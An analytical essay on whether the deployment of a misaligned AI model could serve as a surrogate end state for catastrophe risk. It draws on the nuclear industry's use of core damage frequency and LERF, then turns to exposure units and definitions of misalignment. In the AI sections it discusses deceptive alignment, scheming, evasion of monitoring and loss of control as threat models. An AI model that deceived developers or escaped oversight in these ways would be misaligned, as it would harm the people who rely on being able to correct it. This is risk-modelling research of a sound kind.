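# Deployment of a Misaligned AI Model as a Surrogate End State for Catastrophe Risk

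## How does core damage stand in for public harm in nuclear risk assessment?

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often a complex system will fail badly. They trace chains of events from a first fault to a bad outcome and estimate how often each chain occurs. Nuclear regulators and plant owners have used PRA since the 1970s, but they rarely extend the calculation to deaths among the public. They usually stop at severe damage to the reactor core and use its frequency in place of the frequency of the deaths that might follow. An event used this way, in place of a later harm, is called a surrogate end state.

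Estimating the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) poses a similar problem. There is no record of such catastrophes to count, and the last steps towards one are the hardest to model. An analysis could stop at an earlier event, for example the deployment of a misaligned AI model, which roughly means putting to use an AI system that does not behave as its developers intended. Whether this event could stand in for catastrophe, as core damage stands in for public harm, depends on why core damage works as a surrogate.

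### How a PRA is built

A PRA starts with a list of initiating events, which are disturbances the plant must respond to, such as a burst pipe, a loss of electrical power, a fire or an earthquake. For each one, the analyst draws an event tree. The tree forks wherever a safety system has to act, with one branch for success and one for failure, so every path through it is a possible accident. Each path stops at an end state, where the analyst classifies the outcome. The simplest trees have only two end states: the core stays cool, or it is damaged.

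A reactor goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive products in the fuel keep decaying. European Nuclear Society's *Core meltdown* explains that this residual heat warms up the core if the cooling circuit has a large leak and the emergency cooling fails at the same time. As an example with invented numbers, such a leak might happen once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and emergency cooling might fail once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. This path would then contribute 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ core damage events per reactor-year.

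Emergency cooling fails too rarely for analysts to get the one-in-1,000 figure by counting failures, so they calculate it with a fault tree. The tree starts with the failure of the whole system and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. If two pumps do the same job, both must fail to disable the system, so analysts multiply their failure probabilities. They add the failure probability of a valve that both pumps depend on, because that failure alone would disable the system. Analysts must also account for causes that could disable both pumps together, such as a flood in the pump room, or the result will be far too small.

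A Level 1 PRA adds up the frequencies of every path that ends in core damage to give the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of severe core damage events per reactor per year. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a British reactor project uses the core damage end states of Level 1 as the initiating events of Level 2, which estimates how well the containment building holds up, how much radioactive material escapes, and when. Level 2 has its own US consensus standard, ASME/ANS's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2024). Level 3 estimates the doses people receive from the escaped material, given the weather and the evacuation, and the deaths those doses cause.

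Nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of a power reactor before 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Reactor Safety Study provided one that year and estimated the chance of a core melt at around 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With roughly 500 reactors listed worldwide at the time, that meant one melt every 40 years on average, as GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* calculates, which was more often than people had implicitly assumed. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, both major investigations recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), as the NRC recalled in the Federal Register (1995).

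### What counts as core damage

The NRC's public glossary entry, *Core damage frequency*, loosely defines the term as the likelihood that an accident could damage the fuel, given the reactor's design and operation. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, defines core damage a little more specifically, as severe damage to the fuel in the reactor, with radioactive fission products escaping from it.

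In a PRA, core damage usually means that the core is no longer covered by water and has heated up so far that analysts expect prolonged oxidation and severe damage to a large part of the fuel. To decide whether a given accident sequence reaches that point, they simulate it and check the temperature of the cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel pellets. A common threshold is 1,473 K (1,200 °C), which GlobalSpec traces to the regulatory limits on fuel. An NRC document on performance-based rules gives those limits as 2,200 °F, practically the same temperature, and 17% oxidation. Around that temperature, the zirconium alloy in the cladding reacts quickly with steam, which makes the metal brittle and releases hydrogen and more heat.

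So a sequence with a simulated peak of 1,150 °C doesn't count toward the CDF, but one with a peak of 1,250 °C does. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A sequence can count as core damage before any fuel has melted, because uranium dioxide melts only at around 2,800 °C. Even a melt may not hurt anyone outside the plant. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, and the containment kept nearly all of the radioactive material inside. But a fixed threshold leaves much less room for two teams to disagree about what they are counting, even if they still disagree about the physics in their simulations.

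### The health objectives

After Three Mile Island a presidential commission urged the NRC to spell out its safety philosophy, and the agency took until August 1986 to settle on a policy. It has two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and the risk to society should be comparable to or smaller than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two quantitative health objectives turn these into numbers:

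- For the average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all the other accidents to which Americans are generally subject.
- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

*Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), from EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, gives the background rates behind these objectives. Americans' annual risk of death was about 5 × 10⁻⁴ from accidents and about 2 × 10⁻³ from cancer. One thousandth of these rates is 5 × 10⁻⁷ accident deaths and 2 × 10⁻⁶ cancer deaths per person per year.

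The background rates date from the 1970s, when road accidents made up about half of accidental deaths. White finds a rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ for accidents in 2022, with drug overdoses accounting for much of the rise, and 1.4 × 10⁻³ for cancer. Using these figures would loosen the accident objective and tighten the cancer objective, each by about a third. These changes are small compared with the other uncertainties in the calculation.

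Checking a plant against these objectives directly takes a full Level 3 PRA, and the results depend on wind, rain, traffic, where people live and disputed assumptions about the effects of low radiation doses. The NRC therefore uses two subsidiary values, a CDF of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and a large early release frequency (LERF) of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. LERF is the expected number per reactor-year of large releases of radioactivity that occur before people nearby can be protected, which in practice means before they can evacuate.

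The 10⁻⁴ figure is older than the argument for it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, proposed it in 1980 as a goal for large-scale fuel melt. It chose this figure partly because it doubted that a plant could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. The NRC included the figure in its 1983 trial policy but dropped it from the final policy in 1986. In 1990 the Commission (the appointed members who head the agency) brought it back as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

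LERF was harder to establish. The 1986 policy proposed a limit of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year on any "large release" but left the term undefined. NRC staff tried for years to define it. According to the NRC history, they gave up in 1993 after concluding that a 10⁻⁶ limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives under any definition. An industry guide introduced the large *early* release in 1995, and the staff adopted the idea in 1997 with the looser value of 10⁻⁵.

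### Multiplying frequency by the chance of death

The link from surrogate to harm is one multiplication. Write *fᵢ* for the yearly frequency of accident *i*, and *pᵢ* for the chance that a person living nearby dies if it happens. That person's yearly risk is the sum of *fᵢ* × *pᵢ* over all accidents. Working out every *pᵢ* for every plant is the expensive part, so the NRC puts one very bad value in place of them all:

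risk = Σ *fᵢpᵢ* ≤ *F* × *p*max

Here *F* is the total frequency of the accidents in question, which is the surrogate, and *p*max is the chance of death in the worst of them. A single detailed study can supply *p*max for everybody. The NRC took it from Surry, a plant in Virginia and one of five for which the agency had followed accidents from core damage to health effects in a study that it completed in 1990. For a severe early release at Surry, the chance of prompt death for a person close by was about 0.03. For the release with the worst long-term effects, the chance of fatal cancer was about 0.004. EPRI reproduces the calculation:

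| Event and type of death | Frequency per reactor-year | Chance of death if it happens | Product, per year | Health objective, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large early release, prompt death | 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Core damage, fatal cancer | 10⁻⁴ | 0.004 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Both products fall below their objectives, the first by a little under half and the second by a factor of five. White also works backwards from the objectives. Dividing 5 × 10⁻⁷ by 0.03 gives a tolerable LERF of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵, and dividing 2 × 10⁻⁶ by 0.004 gives a tolerable CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The NRC rounded these two results down to get its own values.

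The second row assumes that containment fails every time the core is damaged, so it does not depend on a Level 2 analysis. For prompt deaths, however, a CDF of 10⁻⁴ multiplied by 0.03 gives 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is six times the objective. A limit on CDF alone therefore cannot show that the risk to people living nearby is low enough. LERF is also needed to show that no more than about one in ten core damage accidents leads to a large early release.

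The value of 0.03 is not quite the worst in the Surry study. White's table of results lists one release, outside the early class, with a 0.034 chance of prompt death. Using that value gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, which doesn't change the conclusion. The bigger distortion is that the calculation overstates the risk. The release that supplied the 0.03 accounts for only 8% of Surry's estimated risk of prompt death, and the one that supplied the 0.004 accounts for less than 0.2% of its cancer risk. Adding up White's rows gives a risk of prompt death of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year, about one-thirtieth of the objective.

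Newer research widens the gap. The NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses simulated selected severe accidents in more detail and found that cores degrade more slowly than older models had assumed, which leaves more time to evacuate. The highest estimated chance of fatal cancer after core damage at Surry fell from 4 × 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. At a CDF of 10⁻⁴, that puts the risk roughly 70 times below the objective. For prompt deaths, EPRI calculates a margin of more than 20,000 and suggests that LERF may no longer be a very meaningful measure. EPRI's members would gain from looser limits, and the result depends on evacuations going to plan and on which accidents were selected. Still, core damage seems less likely to cause deaths than older models implied. Estimates of that likelihood have shifted by a factor of ten or more, but the old benchmark remains usable because it only needs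 an upper bound. A CDF of 10⁻⁴ implies that deaths should be rarer than a certain level, but it is a poor guide to how many there will be.

The ceiling also covers only accidents that damage the core. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that plant risk assessments consider only these accidents, even though used fuel in storage pools is also a serious health hazard. The NRC has applied the same reasoning to pools at permanently closed plants, with a separate guideline. The safety goals exclude sabotage because the Commission saw no basis for measuring its risk.

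### The proposal to make core damage a goal in itself

In August 1996 the advisory committee proposed making the CDF of 10⁻⁴, then a subsidiary benchmark, a fundamental safety goal alongside the health objectives. The NRC's chairman asked the staff for their view, and Callan (1997), the agency's executive director, replied for them in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*.

Callan saw advantages in the change. It would make plain that the NRC acts to prevent core damage whether or not anyone outside the plant gets hurt. The public might understand a core damage goal more easily than one about fractions of cancer risk. The goal would also be less uncertain, because it does not depend on the highly variable physics of what happens after a core melts.

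However, a CDF of 10⁻⁴ is stricter than the health objectives, as the arithmetic above shows, so some plants that meet the health objectives would fail a CDF goal. A CDF goal without a matching goal for containment could also shift effort towards prevention, and a plant with weak containment might easily meet it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted the goals to stay focused directly on public health. Callan advised the Commission to postpone the decision, noting that the staff already used the 10⁻⁴ benchmark and that making it a goal would change little in their daily work.

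William Travers, Callan's successor, returned to the question in March 2000 in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000). He gave three options: make the prevention of core damage a qualitative goal, make the numerical benchmark a goal, or leave the benchmark as a subsidiary objective. Participants at a public workshop the previous November had shown little support for any change. Industry representatives said that promoting the benchmark would in effect create a new and much more conservative goal. The consumer group Public Citizen feared that revised goals would be used to relax the rules, and it doubted that PRAs were valid. Travers recommended adopting the qualitative goal and keeping the benchmark as a subsidiary objective.

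On 27 June 2000 the Commission refused to make the prevention of severe core damage a qualitative safety goal, but agreed that the policy could name core damage frequency and large early release frequency as surrogates for the health objectives (quoted in Travers 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). The staff drafted a revised policy on those lines, but in 2001 the Commission declined to issue it, preferring to wait for a larger revision. According to the NRC history, the 1986 text was still in force, unchanged, in 2025.

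American regulators thus base much of reactor regulation on core damage, even though preventing it is not one of their official goals. Keeping the health objectives above the surrogate is useful because new evidence about the link between them can then count against the surrogate. EPRI's argument about LERF uses evidence in this way, and it would not work if the goal were to avoid a large early release for its own sake.

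### What makes the surrogate work

In 1991 the Commission told its staff to keep in mind the advisory committee's guidelines for subordinate objectives. Such an objective should be consistent with the level above it, simplify that level, help to ensure that plants meet the policy's aims, apply broadly, make sense to the public and fit current PRA practice. It should also not be so conservative that it in effect creates a new policy. These tests are sensible, but they don't explain why core damage passes them.

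Core damage can stand in for public harm largely because it has an agreed criterion. Analysts can compare a calculated cladding temperature with a threshold they fixed in advance. The "large release" of 1986 lacked such a criterion. It had an official frequency before it had a definition, and the NRC abandoned it seven years later.

Analysts measure core damage frequency (CDF) per unit of exposure, the reactor-year, which lets them add and compare frequencies across reactors. A hundred reactors, each with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, should together produce one core damage event a century, which people can check against experience. However, a yearly average can hide short periods of high risk. Callan gives the example of certain shutdown conditions in which a plant's cooling circuit holds less water than usual.

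Fires, floods, broken pipes and power cuts mostly have to damage the core before they can cause a large release from the reactor, so the frequency of core damage also covers many different causes. Weather, evacuation and the biology of radiation matter only later, so estimates of that frequency can leave them out. Travers made a related argument for LERF, which avoids the uncertainties of Level 3 and reflects activities that plant owners control. Core damage also comes early enough that operators can still halt an accident at several stages before containment is breached. The 1986 policy observes that severe core damage can erode public confidence in nuclear power even apart from its effects on health, so few people would consider it pointless to count core damage events that killed nobody.

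Core damage is a useful surrogate for public harm only if there is a bound on how likely a neighbour is to die when it happens. Somebody had to work out that bound for at least one plant. It can be loose, but it has to hold for the reactors being counted, and a figure from Surry fits large water-cooled reactors much better than it fits some of the small new designs.

Trying the same approach on AI requires a few terms from that field. A model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Misalignment means that a model's aims or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller, more specific dataset, to change its behaviour. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act over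 many steps. Deployment means putting a model to real use, as opposed to training or testing it. The candidate surrogate is a misaligned deployment, which happens when a model that meets a stated definition of misalignment goes into a use that meets a stated definition of deployment.

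## What would it mean to count deployments of misaligned AI models?

The calculation would take the same form as the nuclear one. Write *F* for the expected number of misaligned deployments per year, and *P* for the chance that any one of them leads to a catastrophe. Then:

catastrophes per year through this route = *F* × *P*

The formula leaves out some catastrophes. A government could do terrible things with a perfectly obedient model, and a misaligned model could in principle cause serious damage during testing, before deployment.

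*P* also averages over very different kinds of misaligned deployment. If developers stopped deploying mildly misaligned chatbots but went on deploying badly misaligned agents, *F* would fall, *P* would rise, and the risk might hardly change. The NRC avoided this averaging by using the chance of death in the worst accidents at Surry. AI has no equivalent of the Surry study, and the only ceiling on *P* that needs no study is 1, the highest value a probability can have. That makes *F* a ceiling on the frequency of catastrophe through this route, which helps little unless misaligned deployments are extremely rare.

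### What the split is meant to gain

An analyst who uses a surrogate has to choose how close it should be to the final harm. *Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence*, which maps how very advanced AI could go wrong, uses outcomes close to that harm. These are "points of no return", states from which an existential catastrophe is very likely. The paper models these states because the catastrophe itself could play out in too many ways to model in detail. In one of them, AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, and in another they gradually gain influence.

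After a point of no return, the chance of catastrophe is high by definition, so there is little left to estimate about what follows. But nobody has observed such a point, and the frequency of these points is about as hard to estimate as the frequency of catastrophe. An analyst who uses deployment as the end state knows much less about what happens next, but people might be able to observe and count deployments of misaligned models.

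More observations would help analysts validate AI risk models. Analysts normally validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as they can with flood models and flood records. But the catastrophes that AI risk models are about have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, which came up at a workshop of 22 experts.

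A forecast of *F* would be easier to check than a forecast of catastrophes. Suppose an analyst forecasts 0.5 misaligned deployments a year, and investigators find five in two years. If such events occur independently and the forecast is correct, the chance of five or more in two years is only about 0.4%, so the analyst should probably revise the forecast. A forecast of one catastrophe per century could be wrong by a factor of ten for years before anyone could tell.

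Developers can also influence *F* quite directly. Suppose a developer trains 100 candidate models and ten are misaligned. Its tests catch eight, which it scraps, and it releases the other 92. Two of those are misaligned, or just over 2%. If better training halved the number of misaligned candidates, the same tests would let one through. Better tests that caught nine of the original ten would also let one through. In PRA terms, the misaligned candidate is the initiating event, testing is the safety system, and a misaligned deployment is the end state when testing fails.

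Developers have some influence on *P* too, for example by monitoring a model after release or limiting its tools. But *P* also depends on how well other organisations protect their computers and how quickly governments react.

The split does not reduce the overall uncertainty. If two analysts agree on *F* but their values of *P* differ by a factor of 1,000, their estimates of catastrophe will too. They could still agree on some comparisons. If two developers release similarly capable models for similar uses, *P* should be roughly the same for both, and the one with half the misaligned deployments poses about half the risk, whatever *P* is.

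### Misaligned deployments per what?

A frequency needs an exposure unit, such as the reactor-year. At a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, 400 reactors should have 0.04 core damage events a year, or one every 25 years. The reactor-year works well because reactors run for decades and their number changes slowly.

AI models have no such obvious unit. In an invented example, five developers together release 20 models in a year, two of which are misaligned when deployed. Each model stays in service for six months, so on average ten are in service at a time. Each has 100,000 copies running around the clock while in service.

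| Exposure unit | Exposure over the year | Misaligned deployments per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 | 0.1 |
| Model-year | 10 | 0.2 |
| Developer-year | 5 | 0.4 |
| Copy-hour | 8.76 × 10⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Every row describes the same two events, so multiplying exposure by frequency always gives two. But the rows can give different predictions for the following year, because choosing which frequency to hold constant means making a claim about what causes the events. Suppose the same five developers release 40 models, keep each in service for only three months, and run ten times as many copies of each. An analyst who assumes a constant frequency per release would expect four misaligned deployments. Assuming a constant frequency per model-year or per developer-year gives two, and assuming one per copy-hour gives 20.

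The copy-hour looks like the worst unit. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so running more of them does not produce more misaligned models. Counting by copy-hour can also make a bad record look excellent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) mentions that under some aviation requirements, the chance of catastrophic failure must be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. In the invented example, the frequency per copy-hour is less than a quarter of that, even though one release in ten was misaligned. The number of copies matters more for *P*, because a misaligned model with more copies has more chances to do harm.

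The developer-year might suit a regulator that licenses companies, but it treats a company with one release a year like a company with ten. The model-year makes sense for models that become misaligned while in service. For misalignment that comes from training, the release seems the best unit, because each new model is a new chance for training to go wrong. PRA analysts treat equipment that normally stands idle, such as emergency cooling, in much the same way, measuring how often it fails when the plant needs it. Getting a yearly total requires multiplying the frequency per release by the number of releases that year, so anyone who publishes the frequency should also publish the number of releases.

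Analysts would also have to agree on what counts as a release. Under the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors record which versions of a system they are assessing. The options range from a single dated build of one small Llama model to every model from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Suppose each of the 20 releases above came in three builds, and all three builds of a misaligned release shared its flaw. Counting builds instead of releases would triple the yearly total of misaligned deployments, from two to six. The frequency per unit would still be 0.1, because the total number of deployments would also triple, to 60.

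Some AI risk models already have an exposure unit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars. Attacks fit this scheme easily because each attempt is an event with a date.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a company called RobotCorp. The argument allows a chance of less than 1 in 20,000 for harm without human malice. It splits this equally between mistakes and scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims, so scheming gets 1 in 40,000. The unit of exposure matters a great deal, because a chance of 1 in 40,000 per year means one event in 40,000 years on average, while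 the same chance per day means one in about 110 years. The RobotCorp limit also applies to harm rather than to deployments, so it would be compatible with many misaligned deployments that hurt nobody.

### From a state to an event

A 20% chance that an existing model is misaligned is different from a frequency of 0.2 misaligned deployments per model-year. Under a yes-or-no definition, the model either is misaligned or isn't, and the 20% expresses someone's uncertainty about which. Waiting another year does not turn that 20% into 40%. A frequency describes how often something happens, so doubling the exposure should double the number of events.

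Work on AI risk often describes misalignment as a state. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) splits the risk into misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. Researchers can measure these three properties of a model without asking when anything happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats misalignment as a variable that comes in degrees and assigns no numerical probabilities to existential outcomes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) comes closer to describing an event. Its method searches a control system for commands that could be unsafe, and its tables list "Deploy AI System" as a command.

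Nuclear analysts face the same difficulty with backup equipment. An emergency pump may be broken for weeks before anyone needs it. Analysts treat being broken as a state and estimate the chance that the pump is in that state at a random moment. The failure becomes an event with a date when the pump is needed and delivers no water.

Deployment could do the same for a misaligned model. The model may have been misaligned since some point in its training that nobody can identify, but a company can usually say on which day it put the model into use. The expected number of misaligned deployments in a year is then the sum, over all models deployed that year, of the chance that each one is misaligned on that day:

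*F* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ

where *q*₁ is the chance for the first model, *q*₂ for the second, and so on. If a developer plans four releases and puts the chances at 2%, 2%, 5% and 1%, then *F* is 0.10 for that developer and that year. The sum is correct even if the models share flaws. The chance of having at least one misaligned deployment does depend on shared flaws. It is about 9.7% if the four models are independent, but could be as low as 5% if the same underlying fault would affect all of them.

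People would still have to judge each model's chance of being misaligned from test results and knowledge of how it was trained. A single judgement is hard to check, since a model judged 5% likely to be misaligned may turn out either way. But across 200 models with that rating, about ten should turn out to be misaligned, and a much larger number would show that the judgements were too optimistic.

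A company may put the same model into a chatbot in March, a coding tool in May and a customer's own software in June, so it would be simplest to count each model once, at the first use that qualifies as deployment. The count should use the date of deployment, even if people discover the misalignment much later. The count for recent years would therefore tend to be too low and would rise as investigators learned more. Some cases might never come to light, so even the count for older years would be a lower bound, unless investigators also mistook aligned models for misaligned ones.

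A company can also postpone the event without fixing the model. A misaligned model adds nothing to *F* while it sits unused on a server, and adds one on the day somebody deploys it. That seems acceptable for a measure of risk through deployment, but a low *F* is weak evidence of how good a developer is at training aligned models, because the developer might have released very few models.

### How near existing risk models come

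Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established methods of risk analysis have been applied comparatively little to frontier AI. Three works are close enough to the proposal to compare with it: the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues; *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a review by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025); and the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues. None adopts misaligned deployment as an end state or publishes a frequency for it.

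Wisakanto and colleagues call their framework "PRA for AI" and cite core damage as an example of what PRA can quantify. Assessors trace pathways from features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, to harm in the world. They place the harm in one of six severity bands. The lowest band starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest starts at 500 million deaths. They also choose one of nine likelihood bands, most a factor of ten wide, for the chance that harm of this severity occurs within a set period, such as one year or five.

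To estimate that chance, assessors break the pathway into steps. The framework's example multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance of harm if someone does. An assessor could easily include a misaligned deployment as a step, but would still have to estimate the uncertain last part of the pathway, because the calculation ends at harm. A surrogate would let the assessor leave that part out.

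The summary in PRA for AI shows the highest risk level that any scenario reached, whereas a Level 1 PRA adds up the results for its pathways. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Suppose assessors find ten separate pathways to a disaster with four million deaths, each with a chance of 1 in 2,000. Each pathway gets level 6, so the summary shows 6. Together they have a chance of about 1 in 200, which would be level 7. Taking the maximum keeps an average from hiding a severe scenario, but it does not produce a total that people could later compare with a count of events.

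The framework's project page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, suggests several initiating events for AI: a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) followed by hostile use, fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour, a mistake about important information, and a sudden jump in capabilities. The fine-tuning example could produce a misaligned model, but the page doesn't count deploying one as a separate event.

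Touzet and colleagues go through the standard methods of risk analysis and give an AI example for each. One method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts list the parts of a system and the ways each can fail. In the AI example, the part is the process meant to align a model, such as training on human ratings of its answers. The failure is "Deceptive alignment occurs", which roughly means that the model only appears to share its developers' aims. This happens because training rewards answers that trick the reviewers, and it leads the AI to take harmful actions nobody asked for. An extended version of the example rates the severity as catastrophic, the chance of detection as extremely low, and the occurrence as "Low but non-zero".

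That last rating is the closest the three works come to a frequency of misalignment, but it has no number or exposure unit, so it could mean low per training run, per release or per year. It also concerns a failure in training, which leads to a misaligned deployment only if the developer misses the problem and deploys the model.

Their event tree does start with a developer releasing, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can create very convincing phishing schemes. The branches lead to anything from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. A Level 2 PRA similarly starts from core damage. But the danger here comes from criminals who use the model, which need not be misaligned.

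Another of their examples, a bow-tie diagram, is closer in structure to core damage. A bow-tie diagram puts one critical event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Here the critical event is "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent", deceptive alignment is one of the causes, and global catastrophe is one of the consequences. Losing control comes later than most misaligned deployments, so fewer things have to go wrong between it and a catastrophe. It would also be harder to date, because people may lose control of a system gradually, whereas a release usually has a launch day.

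The proposal fits one of the two approaches to risk modeling that Jackson and colleagues compare. In that approach, a risk model combines the frequency of an initiating event, the chance that the chain of later steps runs to completion, and the size of the resulting harm. If the initiating event is the deployment of a misaligned AI model and the harm is a catastrophe, the frequency is *F* and the chance of completion is *P*. The approach has so far produced models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the paper does not propose a complete quantitative model for any risk.

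Some of the reported difficulties are reasons for ending a risk model at deployment. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current models assume the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Workshop participants also doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when the data were so poor. A model that ends at deployment needs fewer quantities and can leave out how attackers, defenders and governments would respond afterwards.

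Workshop participants reached no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probabilities of different events and states depend on each other) or something else suits a given class of AI risk. Researchers who model cyberattacks have a common catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, which lets different teams use the same terms for the same steps. According to Jackson and colleagues, nothing equivalent exists for loss of control. Two teams counting misaligned deployments today would first have to agree on what makes a model misaligned.

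## What makes a model misaligned for counting purposes?

Nuclear analysts can decide whether an accident counts as core damage by comparing a simulated cladding temperature with 1,200 °C. There is no equivalent measurement for misalignment. Defining a misaligned model as one that departs from what its developers intended was enough to set up the calculation, but taken literally, that definition would include a chatbot that gets a historical date wrong.

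Researchers mostly define misalignment to explain what worries them or what they work on, and a definition can do that well without being any use for counting. A countable definition should pass four tests:

- Assessors with the same evidence about a model can apply the definition and mostly reach the same answer.
- It names the thing to count, such as a model, an action or a single step in a model's processing.
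- It is true of some models and false of others. If it were true of all of them, counting misaligned deployments would just mean counting deployments.
- Models that meet it are more likely to cause serious harm later than models that don't.

Core damage does fairly well on all four. Definitions of misalignment tend to do well on some at the expense of others, mainly because a model's motives probably matter most for later harm but are much harder for assessors to see than its behaviour.

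### Motives and knowledge

Paul Christiano, an early developer of methods for training models on human feedback, defines alignment by motive. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called a system aligned if it is trying to do what we want, and misaligned if it isn't. His stereotypical example of misalignment is an AI that wants the long-run future to contain many paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish.

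An assistant that books a flight to Birmingham, Alabama, for a customer who meant the English city is aligned in this sense, because it was trying to do what the customer wanted. Knowing more geography would make it more competent but no more aligned. The distinction probably tracks later harm, because a system that is trying to help will usually accept correction, whereas one with other aims has a reason to hide what it did.

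Researchers have no agreed way to find out what a model is trying to do. We can't infer it from the training objective, just as we can't infer what a particular person wants from evolution's pressure to reproduce. "What we want" is also vague, because "we" might be a user, a company or everyone. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) narrows "we" to developers by defining misalignment as a discrepancy between a system's objectives and the ones its developers intended, but assessors would still need a way to identify the system's objectives.

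*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. If an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, the paper classifies that as a mistake, which is a separate area of risk.

However, they use "knowingly" very broadly, to include cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias and cases where training has taught it to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and a harmful action is good. An assessor would therefore have to decide whether a model acted on a false belief from training or simply lacked information, and I expect two assessors would disagree quite often.

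The definition also requires harm, so it describes incidents. When a company deploys a model, that harm has usually not happened yet. To apply the definition to deployments, an analyst would have to change "causes harm" to "would cause harm" and then estimate what the model would do.

### Breaches of a published standard

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. If a model counts as misaligned when it breaches its developer's document, nobody has to determine its motives, and outsiders can check its answers against the text.

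Two studies suggest that they would often disagree about the result. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to face a company board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, received the whole Model Spec and assessed how five OpenAI models had answered a sample of the requests.

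Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers often report kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three judges had a kappa of 0.42, which implies that they would have agreed about 48% of the time by chance alone. Disagreement between judges can have a large effect on a count. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed on 9.7% when a failure required a majority of judges to object, and on 49.4% when it required only one.

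Human judges may not agree with each other any better. In *SpecEval* (2025), three paid annotators labeled whether each response complied with a statement from the Model Spec. Their kappas were also low, and on average each annotator agreed with the AI judges at least as well as with the other humans. *SpecEval* attributes the low kappas to most responses being compliant, which makes chance agreement very high.

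That is a fair statistical point, but it is less reassuring for someone counting breaches. Suppose two raters each flag five responses out of 100, and only two responses are flagged by both. They agree on 94 responses, and kappa is about 0.37. But they agree on only two of the eight responses that either flagged, and those eight are the ones that matter for the count.

Flaws in the document can also cause a breach. All five OpenAI models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests where their answers differed strongly. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other or had more than one plausible reading. A model given contradictory instructions will breach one of them whatever it does, so an assessor can learn little from the breach about how dangerous the model is.

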